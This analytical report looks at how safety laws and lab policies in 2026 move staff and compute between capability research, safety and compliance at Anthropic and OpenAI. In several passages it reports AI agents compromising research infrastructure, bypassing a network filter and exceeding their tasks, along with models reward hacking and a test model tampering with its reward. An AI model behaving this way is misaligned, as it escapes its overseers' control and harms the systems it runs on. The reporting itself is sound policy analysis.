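There are good reasons to doubt that these trends reflect how researchers spend their time. If they did, they would be important, since the company with the strongest reputation for safety would be moving away from it. Finke suggests that Anthropic's safety share might not have changed, and that the teams behind products such as Claude Code might just have started to publish more. One reader of the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had apparently not searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include them.

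Another reader raised a problem that is harder to fix. Labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, because rivals would use it, but they are often willing to publish safety work. A count of publications therefore omits much of their capability research. DeepMind has the opposite problem, since it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers its safety share. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capability results after about six months, but the reader replied that they mostly don't.

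The count also gives a one-page blog post the same weight as a paper that took a team a year. Finke proposes weighting items by the number of authors, which would help. The weighted count would still omit almost all compliance work, because labs send Model Reports to the AI Office rather than posting them on a research blog. A lab that moved safety researchers to writing these reports would publish less safety research, and readers could mistake the drop for a loss of interest in safety.

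### Looking for a change in August 2025 or January 2026

If the laws had moved a lot of research effort, the data might show a change around August 2025, when the EU duties began, or January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The available series cover the following periods.

| Series | Period | Values | Shows safety separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safety work as a share of research compute | One week in July 2026 | About 6% | Yes |
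| Anthropic: compute spending outside paying customers | 2025 and first half of 2026 | At least 62%, then at least 73% | No |
| OpenAI: research share of compute spending (Epoch AI) | 2024 and 2025 | About three quarters, then about half | No |
| Anthropic: research work that Claude "leads" | August 2025 to August 2026 | About 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | No |
| Safety share of publications at three labs | Up to the end of 2025 | Up at OpenAI, slightly up at DeepMind, down at Anthropic | Yes |
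| Anthropic: all employees | End of September 2026 | About 5,300 | No |

Two of the series, both from Anthropic, cover time before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. In the spending figures, the minimum share going to research rose from 62% to 73%, but the true share could have risen by more, stayed the same or fallen. The company was also changing too fast for a comparison of two periods to isolate the law's effect. Its compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, and its revenue was about 14 times as high.

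OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, and the EU duties applied from August 2025. Annual figures can't show whether the share fell before or after the duties began. Growth in paid and free use would also lower the share, and because the total was growing, a lower share doesn't necessarily mean less research.

Anthropic's automation series starts in the same month as the EU duties, so there is no earlier data to compare. The series covers the start of SB 53, and the steep rise came afterwards, but better models are a much more likely cause than a disclosure law. The series also measures who does the research, not what the research is for. The rise makes every other comparison across 2026 harder to interpret, because the same number of researchers could do far more work in August than in January.

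Finke's data are too sparse to help with either date. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, and at that rate it would have published two or three between August and December 2025. The curves assume that the share changes continuously, so they would smooth over a sudden jump. The confidence intervals for the three companies also overlap or nearly overlap. Much of what labs published that autumn must have come from research they began before August.

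A sharp break would be surprising even in perfect data, because labs knew the rules in advance and could prepare early. They could also wait, since the EU delayed enforcement and gave older models extra time. The lack of a visible change is therefore weak evidence that the laws had no effect. It does count against a very large effect, such as a lab devoting a third of its research compute to safety because of SB 53. Safety made up 6% of Anthropic's research compute in July 2026, so no shift that large had happened there.

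### Measures that could answer the question

The most developed proposal, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), is for each company to log every job its chips run, including the hours used, the type of chip, the model, the user and the kind of work. The company would then classify each job as capability research or something else and publish the totals, which auditors could check. These records would be used to verify an agreed slowdown. In the paper's worked example, capability research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

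Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand a company trying to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be tolerable for checking a fall from 66% to 20%, but much less useful for tracking safety research, because if the error is in percentage points of compute, it is as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported.

Their records could show the first kind of diversion, from capability research to safety, but not the second, from open-ended safety research to compliance work, because both of those uses count as "something else". A lab could solve this by adding a field to each entry for whether a rule required the job. Someone would have to decide borderline cases, such as a test that the lab had always run and that the EU Code now requires.

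The missing record of people's time matters more than the missing compute field. A sample of capability and safety researchers could note each month how many days they spent on each project and whether a legal duty was the reason. If a lab also kept its teams' plans from the start of each quarter, an evaluator could compare them with the work done and ask why a project had stopped. These records would come closer than any existing figure to showing what the lab would have done without the law. Researchers' explanations would be imperfect, since someone who dislikes paperwork may blame it for a project that was failing anyway. Teams should therefore write their plans before a release is in sight.

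The same records would need to distinguish new hires from existing researchers moved from other work. Annual headcounts do not show this difference, but following individuals over time would.

Labs will resist publishing a monthly account of which projects gained or lost researchers. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company gave it access to internal data but kept the right to redact what METR published. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A monthly account of staffing changes would be just as useful to a rival.

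Outside evaluators could privately read a lab's account of how it divides its research and publish a few totals. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor its published metrics. Adding researcher time to those metrics would take little effort. The AI Office could also request this information in confidence, although its requests so far have concerned particular risks and incidents.

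It is too late to collect good records for the months before August 2025, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, too soon for a useful baseline. Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, so a lab that started recording its researchers' time in early 2027 would have almost a year of data before the first audit. It could then see which people the auditors' requests took away from their work.

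## Reorganisations at labs after incidents and under their own policies

Labs don't publish regular records of how their researchers spend their time, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI described several occasions when they moved staff or stopped research for safety reasons. Neither company cited a law as the reason. The cases still help in judging mandates because they show whom managers choose when they need safety work quickly, and what happens to the work those people leave.

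### Anthropic's move of product engineers

The largest of these moves with a published headcount began in early April 2026, before that summer's security incidents, although Anthropic described it in a post about them on 31 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team had concluded months earlier that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing access controls and monitoring could not handle.

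Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from capability work to security and to safeguards, the measures that prevent dangerous use of a model. They came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic did not disclose how many researchers moved, although that number would best measure the loss to capability research.

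Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers worked full time on this for two to three months, the effort took 25 to 38 person-years. That is at least 20 times the 1.25 person-years per model that The Future Society's estimate implies for testing. Security may well take more of labs' labour than the testing that most estimates focus on.

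The work was mostly conventional security engineering. Staff reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure. A good product engineer can learn to do much of this in weeks, which is probably why Anthropic could take most of the people it needed from product teams.

The law may have had some influence. The EU and California rules on securing model weights already applied by April, and the EU Code also calls for some of the same work, such as cutting access rights. Anthropic attributes the effort to its own assessment of the threat, which is believable given the early start, but a manager who wanted 150 engineers could also have cited the Code.

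### What the labs stopped, and for how long

Both companies also interrupted training. The table lists the interruptions they described, together with OpenAI's later pause in September.

| Lab and date (2026) | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | An RL run for Mythos Preview | Anthropic discarded three days of training | Training restarted from an earlier version |
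| Anthropic, April | Changes to the RL environments in use | About a month | Repaired environments needed new certification |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Not stated | Both resumed under stricter rules |
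| OpenAI, from 20 July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each run | Staff cleared runs one at a time |
| OpenAI, July to August | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra runs outside the most secure environments | No common end date | Staff moved safety and alignment runs first |
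| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | No end date given | OpenAI made resumption depend on new safeguards |

The April freeze at Anthropic shows how capability researchers can lose time without changing jobs. Anthropic's teams were producing RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, faster than reviewers could check them. Models were reward hacking, meaning they exploited flaws in the scoring to collect rewards without doing the task. The company had also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

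During the freeze, the monitoring teams rebuilt the software that runs the environments, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Many people whose job was to make models more capable must have spent weeks on quality control, which a count of staff by team would not show. Some of that work also helped make models more capable, because a model learns little of value from a broken task.

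OpenAI's interruptions began on 20 July, when it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tight restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen and attack-test its research environments and extend its monitoring, and acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the paused work included training related to Astra, OpenAI's next major model, and to later versions.

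A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI delayed the model, perhaps the first time a frontier lab had publicly held one back over its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own post, which names the attack as one of two developments that made the work more urgent.

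The phrase "two-week pause" is therefore accurate for only one kind of work. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but some smaller jobs had resumed within days of the July shutdown. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown started or when it would end, according to a Guardian report relayed in The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. Mia Glaese, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, said in August that the company was still very far from normal.

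OpenAI paused again in late September. This pause was broader than the one in the summer because it covered evaluation and most tool use as well as training. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which draws on the Associated Press, attributes it to agents that had behaved unpredictably on US government websites and gone beyond their assigned tasks. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) instead attributes it to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September.

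Pauses also interrupt safety work. Anthropic's August pause interrupted the kind of cyber testing that a lab needs for a Model Report under the EU Code, and OpenAI's September pause must have interrupted some experiments on alignment (research into making models behave as intended). Safety researchers who study the newest models need the same computing clusters as capability researchers, so they have to wait too, even though a pause is often described as moving time from capability research to safety. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving safety researchers' work to the secure environments first.

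### OpenAI's engineers and chips

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had also moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He called this a "proactive incident", meaning that a company treats security as an emergency before one has happened. He gave no headcount, start date or end date. "Production engineers" probably means the people who build and run OpenAI's services, so the figure does not show that a quarter of its researchers or of its whole staff moved. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* reports that many teams put other work on hold for security, which suggests a wider disruption than Brockman's figure alone does.

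OpenAI did some of the work with the Astra model, using it to search the company's systems for weaknesses and help fix them. Brockman cited this in response to the interviewer's complaint that OpenAI should have acted sooner, since it had been warning about such models in February. He argued that a few months earlier the models would have been much less capable and the company would have made much less progress. That may be true of finding obscure flaws, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to check whether the existing test environment really had no route to the internet.

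OpenAI has published better data on how it allocates compute than on how it allocates staff. In the week after 7 August, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The allocation to other models rose by 17.2% that week, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by about 2%.

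Researchers had evidently moved their experiments to models with fewer restrictions. The safety rule delayed work on Astra, but most of the chips stayed in RL research. OpenAI likewise concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The data cover only RL workloads over a single week, and they don't show how useful the substitute experiments were. A researcher who wants to know how Astra behaves may learn much less from an older model.

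The earlier shutdown on 20 July restricted the service that all such training relied on, and RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI gave no percentage for that drop. Most of the Astra-class RL compute used between then and 6 August went to runs that tested the safety and security improvements. A log of chips by model would have recorded this safety work only as Astra training.

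If mandates work the same way, their effect on capability research will depend on what they restrict. A lab that must delay one model until its evaluation is complete can use the freed chips for the next model. If the rule covers every run above a certain capability, researchers have fewer alternatives and the lab is more likely to lose research time.

Some safety measures continue to use compute after a pause ends. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over all RL training and evaluations with tools for its stronger models, and it estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023. Monitoring could considerably raise a lab's published "safety share" even though it may produce no new knowledge about alignment.

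### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While OpenAI was adding engineers to security, it was also reorganising the staff who assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this group, its Preparedness team, at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The change was described as part of a streamlining, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026), and came while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

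OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, so the dispute is mostly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

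Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI may be doing about as much safety work as before, and its risk specialists' advice could be harder to ignore now that they work beside the engineers who build the systems. The main danger is that no single group sees all of a model's risks together. The Next Web also points out that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow Astra in August. Someone there still had the authority to slow the model after the reorganisation, which is some evidence that the change did not disable the process.

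Earlier in 2026, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team and transferred the seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team promoted the company's stated mission, so its closure is poor evidence that OpenAI reduced its technical alignment research.

Departures reduce a lab's capacity more clearly than new reporting lines do. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety back into research. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of its rules on confidential information. According to The Insider, the researchers said they had been fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, while OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety or speaking out. One of the three said the reason he was given concerned his communication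 with METR, the outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face attack. He regarded that communication as part of his job. If other staff come to see contact with outside evaluators as risky, labs will find it harder to staff that work.

The laws would probably not have prevented any of this. The EU Code calls for clear responsibility and appropriate resources, but a lab can meet those terms with either one central team or several specialists who report to an executive.

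### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for itself, before the laws existed. In earlier versions, once a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards against theft and misuse, and it pledged to pause development if it could not make them adequate.

That condition gave security and safeguards teams a strong claim on staff, since a missing safeguard could delay the company's main product. A recruiting post, *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, shows the effect on hiring by linking the need for more machine-learning staff to the same risks that had led Anthropic to apply ASL-3, the policy's third level of protection. The post asks for a strong background in machine learning but "no specific safety experience".

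The recruiting post's wording suggests that a lab can build some safeguards with capable engineers from outside the small pool of safety specialists. Hiring them spares the lab's existing research, but some would otherwise have done capability work at a rival, so the hiring may divert effort from research elsewhere in the industry instead. A recruiting post can't show how many people joined or whether anyone had to leave a research project in the meantime.

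On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the motive in its title. Anthropic reasoned similarly in August, when it distinguished pacing within a company, which the company can do alone, from pacing across the field, which requires verifiable coordination by government and industry.

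The case for the change is reasonable. If one lab stops while the others continue, it gives up its influence over the technology and may not make anyone safer. Outsiders also can't rely on a promise that a company expects to break under pressure. But a binding promise is most useful when labs are competing. Without one, the people who want to stop have to persuade their colleagues each time, and those colleagues can point to a rival's release date.

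The new policy relies more on public plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy, and acknowledges that many of them will need large efforts across departments. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but would not stop a training run. A promise to pause would become enforceable if a lab included it in its framework under California's SB 53, so a lab with doubts about keeping that promise has a good reason to set a goal instead.

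About six weeks after the revision took effect, Anthropic began moving its 150 product engineers. The company evidently did not need a binding pledge to redirect staff. But the move mainly delayed product features, and most people returned within a few months. The old pledge concerned an open-ended halt to development, and nothing Anthropic did in 2026 tested whether it would accept such a halt without a binding pledge.

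Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its policy, but plans to cover more of the training process. In its August statement about Astra, OpenAI presented its response as based on the Preparedness Framework and compared it with June 2025, when it expanded testing and security because models were approaching the "High" threshold for biology. Thresholds can therefore redirect work even when no regulator enforces them, although a company can change its own thresholds at any time.

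### From voluntary moves to mandated ones

The two labs gave numbers only for the product and production engineers they moved. Capability research mainly lost time rather than staff. Anthropic moved some researchers from pretraining and RL, but most teams returned to their earlier work, and neither company has described a lasting transfer of capability researchers to safety.

It is harder to tell whether open-ended safety research suffered. The summer's incidents prompted some new research at Anthropic, where researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, to see what would have happened without the spring's repairs. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. No law required this experiment, and it addresses a question that matters well beyond one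 release. But the people who ran it, and those who used interpretability to investigate the incidents, must have put other work aside, and Anthropic has not said what that work was.

Labs will probably also rely on product engineers for mandated security work, which needs similar skills. They are much less likely to do so for evaluation, because the Code's qualifications for evaluators describe people with research experience. A lab can't meet those qualifications by borrowing engineers from a product team for three months.

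The timing also differs. Anthropic chose when to start and set its own criteria for when people could go back. Required evaluations recur with every major release, and reports need regular updates, so the team doing this work has no end date. A lab that can put 25 person-years into emergency work in one spring may still struggle to give up three specialists permanently.

Companies also choose which staff moves to publicise. Both companies published their accounts after embarrassing incidents, when they had a strong reason to show how many people they had put on security. A lab that moved safety researchers to a product launch would have little reason to write a post about it. OpenAI's August account also appeared 16 days after the AI Office gained its power to enforce the EU rules, so even this reaction to an incident may have been partly a response to the law. A better test would be a major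 release under the Code by a lab with no recent incident, with a record of who did the evaluations and what they had been working on the month before.

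## Models and proposals for dividing one lab's effort

In 2026, managers at Anthropic and OpenAI decided which staff and chips to move, and the safety laws in force leave such decisions to managers. Some researchers and policy groups would prefer a rule on how much of a lab's budget or compute goes to safety research. No frontier lab has worked under such a rule, so predictions of its effect on research come from economic models, which can show how the trade-offs work but rely on assumed numbers.

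### Proposals to set the shares by rule

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. TIME counted 24 experts behind the paper, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Science* published it in May 2024, according to the University of Oxford (2024).

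Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues argue that without more safety research, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept that risk. They don't promise that a third would be enough, and they doubt anyone knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Their list of research problems goes beyond making a lab's own models safe and includes tools to detect and defend against influence operations, biological risks and cyberattacks, so a lab could reach a third with less alignment research than the figure suggests. Anthropic's 6% is hard to compare with the third because it is a share of chips, not money, and may cover a narrower range of work.

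*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies the rule to compute. The group published it on 5 August 2026, about a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support ways of "pacing" automated AI development. In one of its four options, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split.

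The customer minimum maintains revenue while limiting capability research. It also creates a loophole, since a lab could sell another firm access to its model, and that firm could use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Companies could meet the safety minimum partly by donating compute to outside non-profits.

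The group would start the safety minimum at around 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked. A minimum that low would do little harm even if labs spent all of it on capability research. The group recommends running pilots now at 5% to 20%. It is confident about aggressive pacing only from roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

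The AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling on the risk a company may run each month, as estimated by independent assessors, would be even better than fixed compute shares if governments could carry it out well. A ceiling would slow a lab most when its models were most dangerous, whereas fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. But the group concedes that a ceiling on near-term risk may not reward long-run safety research, the kind that required work is most likely to crowd out. A fixed minimum share therefore has at least one advantage.

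The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing with almost no preparation. Commenters on its post disagreed. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions compute allocation, and another noted that the only example of employee-level access for outside evaluators, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary. Blog comments are weak evidence about the law, but the concern about access is reasonable because a company could withdraw voluntary access just when an audit began to constrain its training.

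The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes first identifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. The government would reward a lab for moving compute and talent to other uses only after the lab crossed a threshold. Those uses could include serving customers, building applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer and society more resilient. IFP offers some thresholds only as illustrations, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption standard.

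IFP does not claim that current automation justifies any of this, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines in advance. These would cover how to split effort between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. The plan does not set the size of the reward, though IFP suggests contracts under which CAISI would subsidise compute for labs' alignment teams.

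The choice of unit affects staffing. IFP explicitly names talent, and a share of the research budget would include salaries. The AI Futures minimums apply only to chips, so a lab could meet them without reassigning any researchers.

### How moving compute changes the pace

Gan's model of a single lab can be used to calculate how long a delay such a shift would cause. At baseline, the lab devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the period from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months at baseline, a figure Gan takes from an example by the AI Futures Project.

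Capability advances at this pace:

pace = research productivity of the current model × √(capability share × total compute)

The pace of progress grows with the square root of capability research compute, so a lab that doubles this compute advances only about 41% faster. The pace also rises over time because total compute doubles every six months and better models do research faster. By the end of the period, the same compute produces ten times as much progress as at the start.

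Suppose a rule makes the lab move five percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research. Capability research falls from 50% to 45%, safety research rises from 5% to 10%, and the remaining 45% is unchanged. Capability research now has nine tenths of its former compute. Because the pace of progress varies with the square root of that compute, and the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95, the pace is about 5% lower at any given date and capability level.

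In Gan's model, a lab working at a 5% lower pace takes about 18.6 months to make the progress the baseline lab makes in 18, a delay of some 18 days. The delay is shorter than the 5% that would bring the period to about 19 months, because the slower lab reaches each level later, when it has more chips. Gan calculates this by adding up research capacity, the square root of the compute used for capability research. This capacity doubles every 12 months, half as fast as compute, so the baseline lab accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units, by month 18. The slower lab needs the same total but accumulates it at 0.95 of the rate, so it finishes in month T, where 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/0.95, which gives T ≈ 18.6.

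The lab gains safety knowledge. Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns something by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth. With the extra 18 days, the lab ends the period with about 25% more safety knowledge than at baseline.

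The same equations give a rough estimate of the larger proposed shares' effects. The table below applies the proposed one-third share to research compute, although Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed it for budgets. The last column includes spillover, the capability gain that safety research produces as a side effect. It uses the rate Gan assumes in scenarios with spillover, where a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. The lengths below the baseline are calculated from the model's equations.

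| Allocation | Capability | Safety | Customers | Length without spillover | Length with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| Five points moved to safety | 45% | 10% | 45% | 18.6 months | 18.5 months |
| One third of research compute for safety | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 19.8 months | 19.3 months |
| AI Futures minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% | 33.1 months | 28.3 months |

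Giving a third of research compute to safety would delay the endpoint by less than two months. The AI Futures minimums would delay it by 10 to 15 months, mostly because they also raise the customer share. If safety research took 25% and customers stayed at 45%, the period would last about 21 months. The AI Futures Project used a different, more detailed model for its own projections, so the last row shows only what its shares would produce in this model.

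### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The five percentage points could instead come from the customers' share, for a split of 50%, 10% and 40%. Every new capability would then arrive on schedule, but customers would have less computing power in the meantime. Gan compares the two options by how much risk each removes for a given loss of service to customers.

Taking the compute from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but the lab also spends more months with each dangerous model. In the baseline, the added knowledge improves safety more than the extra months reduce it.

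Slower capability research makes customers wait longer for better models, and possibly for more compute. Once the lab reaches the endpoint, it no longer needs capability research, which frees half its chips. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If they can't use any more than before, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less.

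In the baseline calibration, the break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the endpoint. Above that share, taking extra safety compute from customers reduces risk more per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research, and below it, less. This comparison starts from a lab that has already raised its safety share to about 15% by taking compute from customers. For that lab, taking more compute directly from customers reduces risk by 0.084 on Gan's scale per unit of lost service. Slowing capability research reduces risk by 0.062 per unit if customers can use all the freed chips later and by 0.111 if they can use none.

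The answer also depends on how much of its compute the lab spends on capability research, again because of diminishing returns. The larger the research share, the less speed the last percentage point adds. Taking one point from capability research delays the endpoint by about 0.16 months if the research share is 35%, 0.11 months if it is 50%, and 0.09 months if it is 65%. When the share is above 64%, taking compute from capability research causes less delay than taking it from customers, however many freed chips customers could use. When the share is below 42%, taking compute from customers causes less delay, even if they could use none of the freed chips.

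Gan applies this to Anthropic's accounts. In early 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This is above the 64% threshold, so on this reading capability research should be worthwhile. But that spending covers more than research, and the 2025 minimum of 62% is just below the threshold. The true research share could be above or below 64% in each period.

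Other assumptions can also reverse the answer. Gan values customer services by the square root of the compute and model quality behind them. With a fourth root, the value of extra compute to customers falls off faster, so the loss from taking more of it away soon becomes large, and taking compute from capability research loses less value in both redeployment cases. With a power of three quarters, taking it from customers loses less in both. Gan describes the choice of curve as a judgement about how to value services, not an estimate.

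The size of the requirement also matters, because each further unit of compute taken from customers hurts them more as their share shrinks. If a lab raised its safety share to about 28% by taking compute only from customers, they would be left with 22%. Taking the next unit from capability research would then do less harm, even if customers could use all the freed chips later. A small safety minimum might reasonably come from customers' compute, while a very large one should also slow capability research.

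Timing matters more than the source at modest budgets. Gan finds that a safety share that starts above a third of compute and then falls leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe, compared with 58% for a constant share that causes the same loss of service. Knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, and setting aside a given share of compute takes less service from customers early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

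This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures plan to start the safety minimum at 5% and raise it later. The two are compatible if the low start is a pilot before Automated Coder, when Gan's period begins. A slow increase after that point would waste the most valuable months, unless better models make safety research much more productive. In Gan's calibration, that productivity would have to more than triple over the period before raising the safety share relative to the customer share could make sense. The AI Futures Project does expect later models to help a great deal with alignment, so it disagrees with Gan about how safety research works.

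### Assumed risks and missing people

The risk figures in this model rest on assumptions and are not forecasts of what a rule would achieve. Gan takes the baseline lab's 75% chance of losing control of its AI at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance to 40%, based on another judgement in the same example. With those inputs, the equations imply that the five-point shift lowers the chance to about 63% if the five points come from capability research and about 65% if they come from serving customers.

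Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe. The break-even point stays at 63.5% because it depends on how taking compute from capability research compares with taking it from customers, not on the overall level of risk. The break-even point is more sensitive to the productivity of safety research. At a tenth of the baseline productivity, taking compute from capability research removes less risk than taking the same amount from customers, because the slowdown leaves the lab with dangerous models for longer and it learns little from the delay.

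The model also includes compute but not staff, and specialists are much harder to move between tasks than chips. If a lab doubled its safety compute without hiring anyone to design the experiments, its learning might rise by much less than a fifth. A law that occupied half of a lab's biosecurity specialists but almost none of its chips would have no effect in the model.

The model also cannot represent a shift from open-ended safety research to compliance work, because it has a single category for safety. Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and that the lab has no aims of its own. Real labs have their own aims and know more about their research than any regulator does, and both facts affect how they respond to a rule.

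### Rewarding what a manager can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their aims was to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

A simple version has two tasks. The employee finds both equally tiring, so how tiring the work is depends only on the total number of hours. The employer pays a bonus of b1 for each hour's worth of results on the first task and b2 on the second. The employee will spend every hour on the task with the higher bonus, and will divide the hours only if b1 = b2. If the employer can't measure results on the second task, b2 has to be zero, and any positive b1 then leads the employee to work only on the first. An employer who needs both tasks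 done may do better to pay no bonus and rely on the work people are willing to do for a salary.

Suppose an interpretability researcher spends 15 hours a week on evaluations for a Model Report and 25 hours studying deception in models. Her manager can count finished evaluations and see whether the report was on time, but may need two years to tell a good idea about deception from a bad one. If promotions start to depend on finished evaluations, she has a reason to spend 30 hours on evaluations and only 10 on deception, even though nobody has told her to stop her research. She still does 40 hours of safety work a week, and the lab's compliance record improves.

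The same problem arises between a regulator and a lab. The AI Office can penalise a lab for an incomplete Model Report, but not for abandoning a promising project that no law required. Stricter enforcement of the reporting duties would give labs a stronger reason to assign their specialists' time to reports. The reports would get better, but a lab's safety work as a whole could get worse if the lost research mattered more.

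A minimum compute share would also distort effort, by rewarding safety research that uses a lot of chips. A theorist who works out a new argument on paper would add nothing to the total. A lab short of its minimum near the end of a quarter could run a larger version of an experiment, even if nobody expected to learn more from it.

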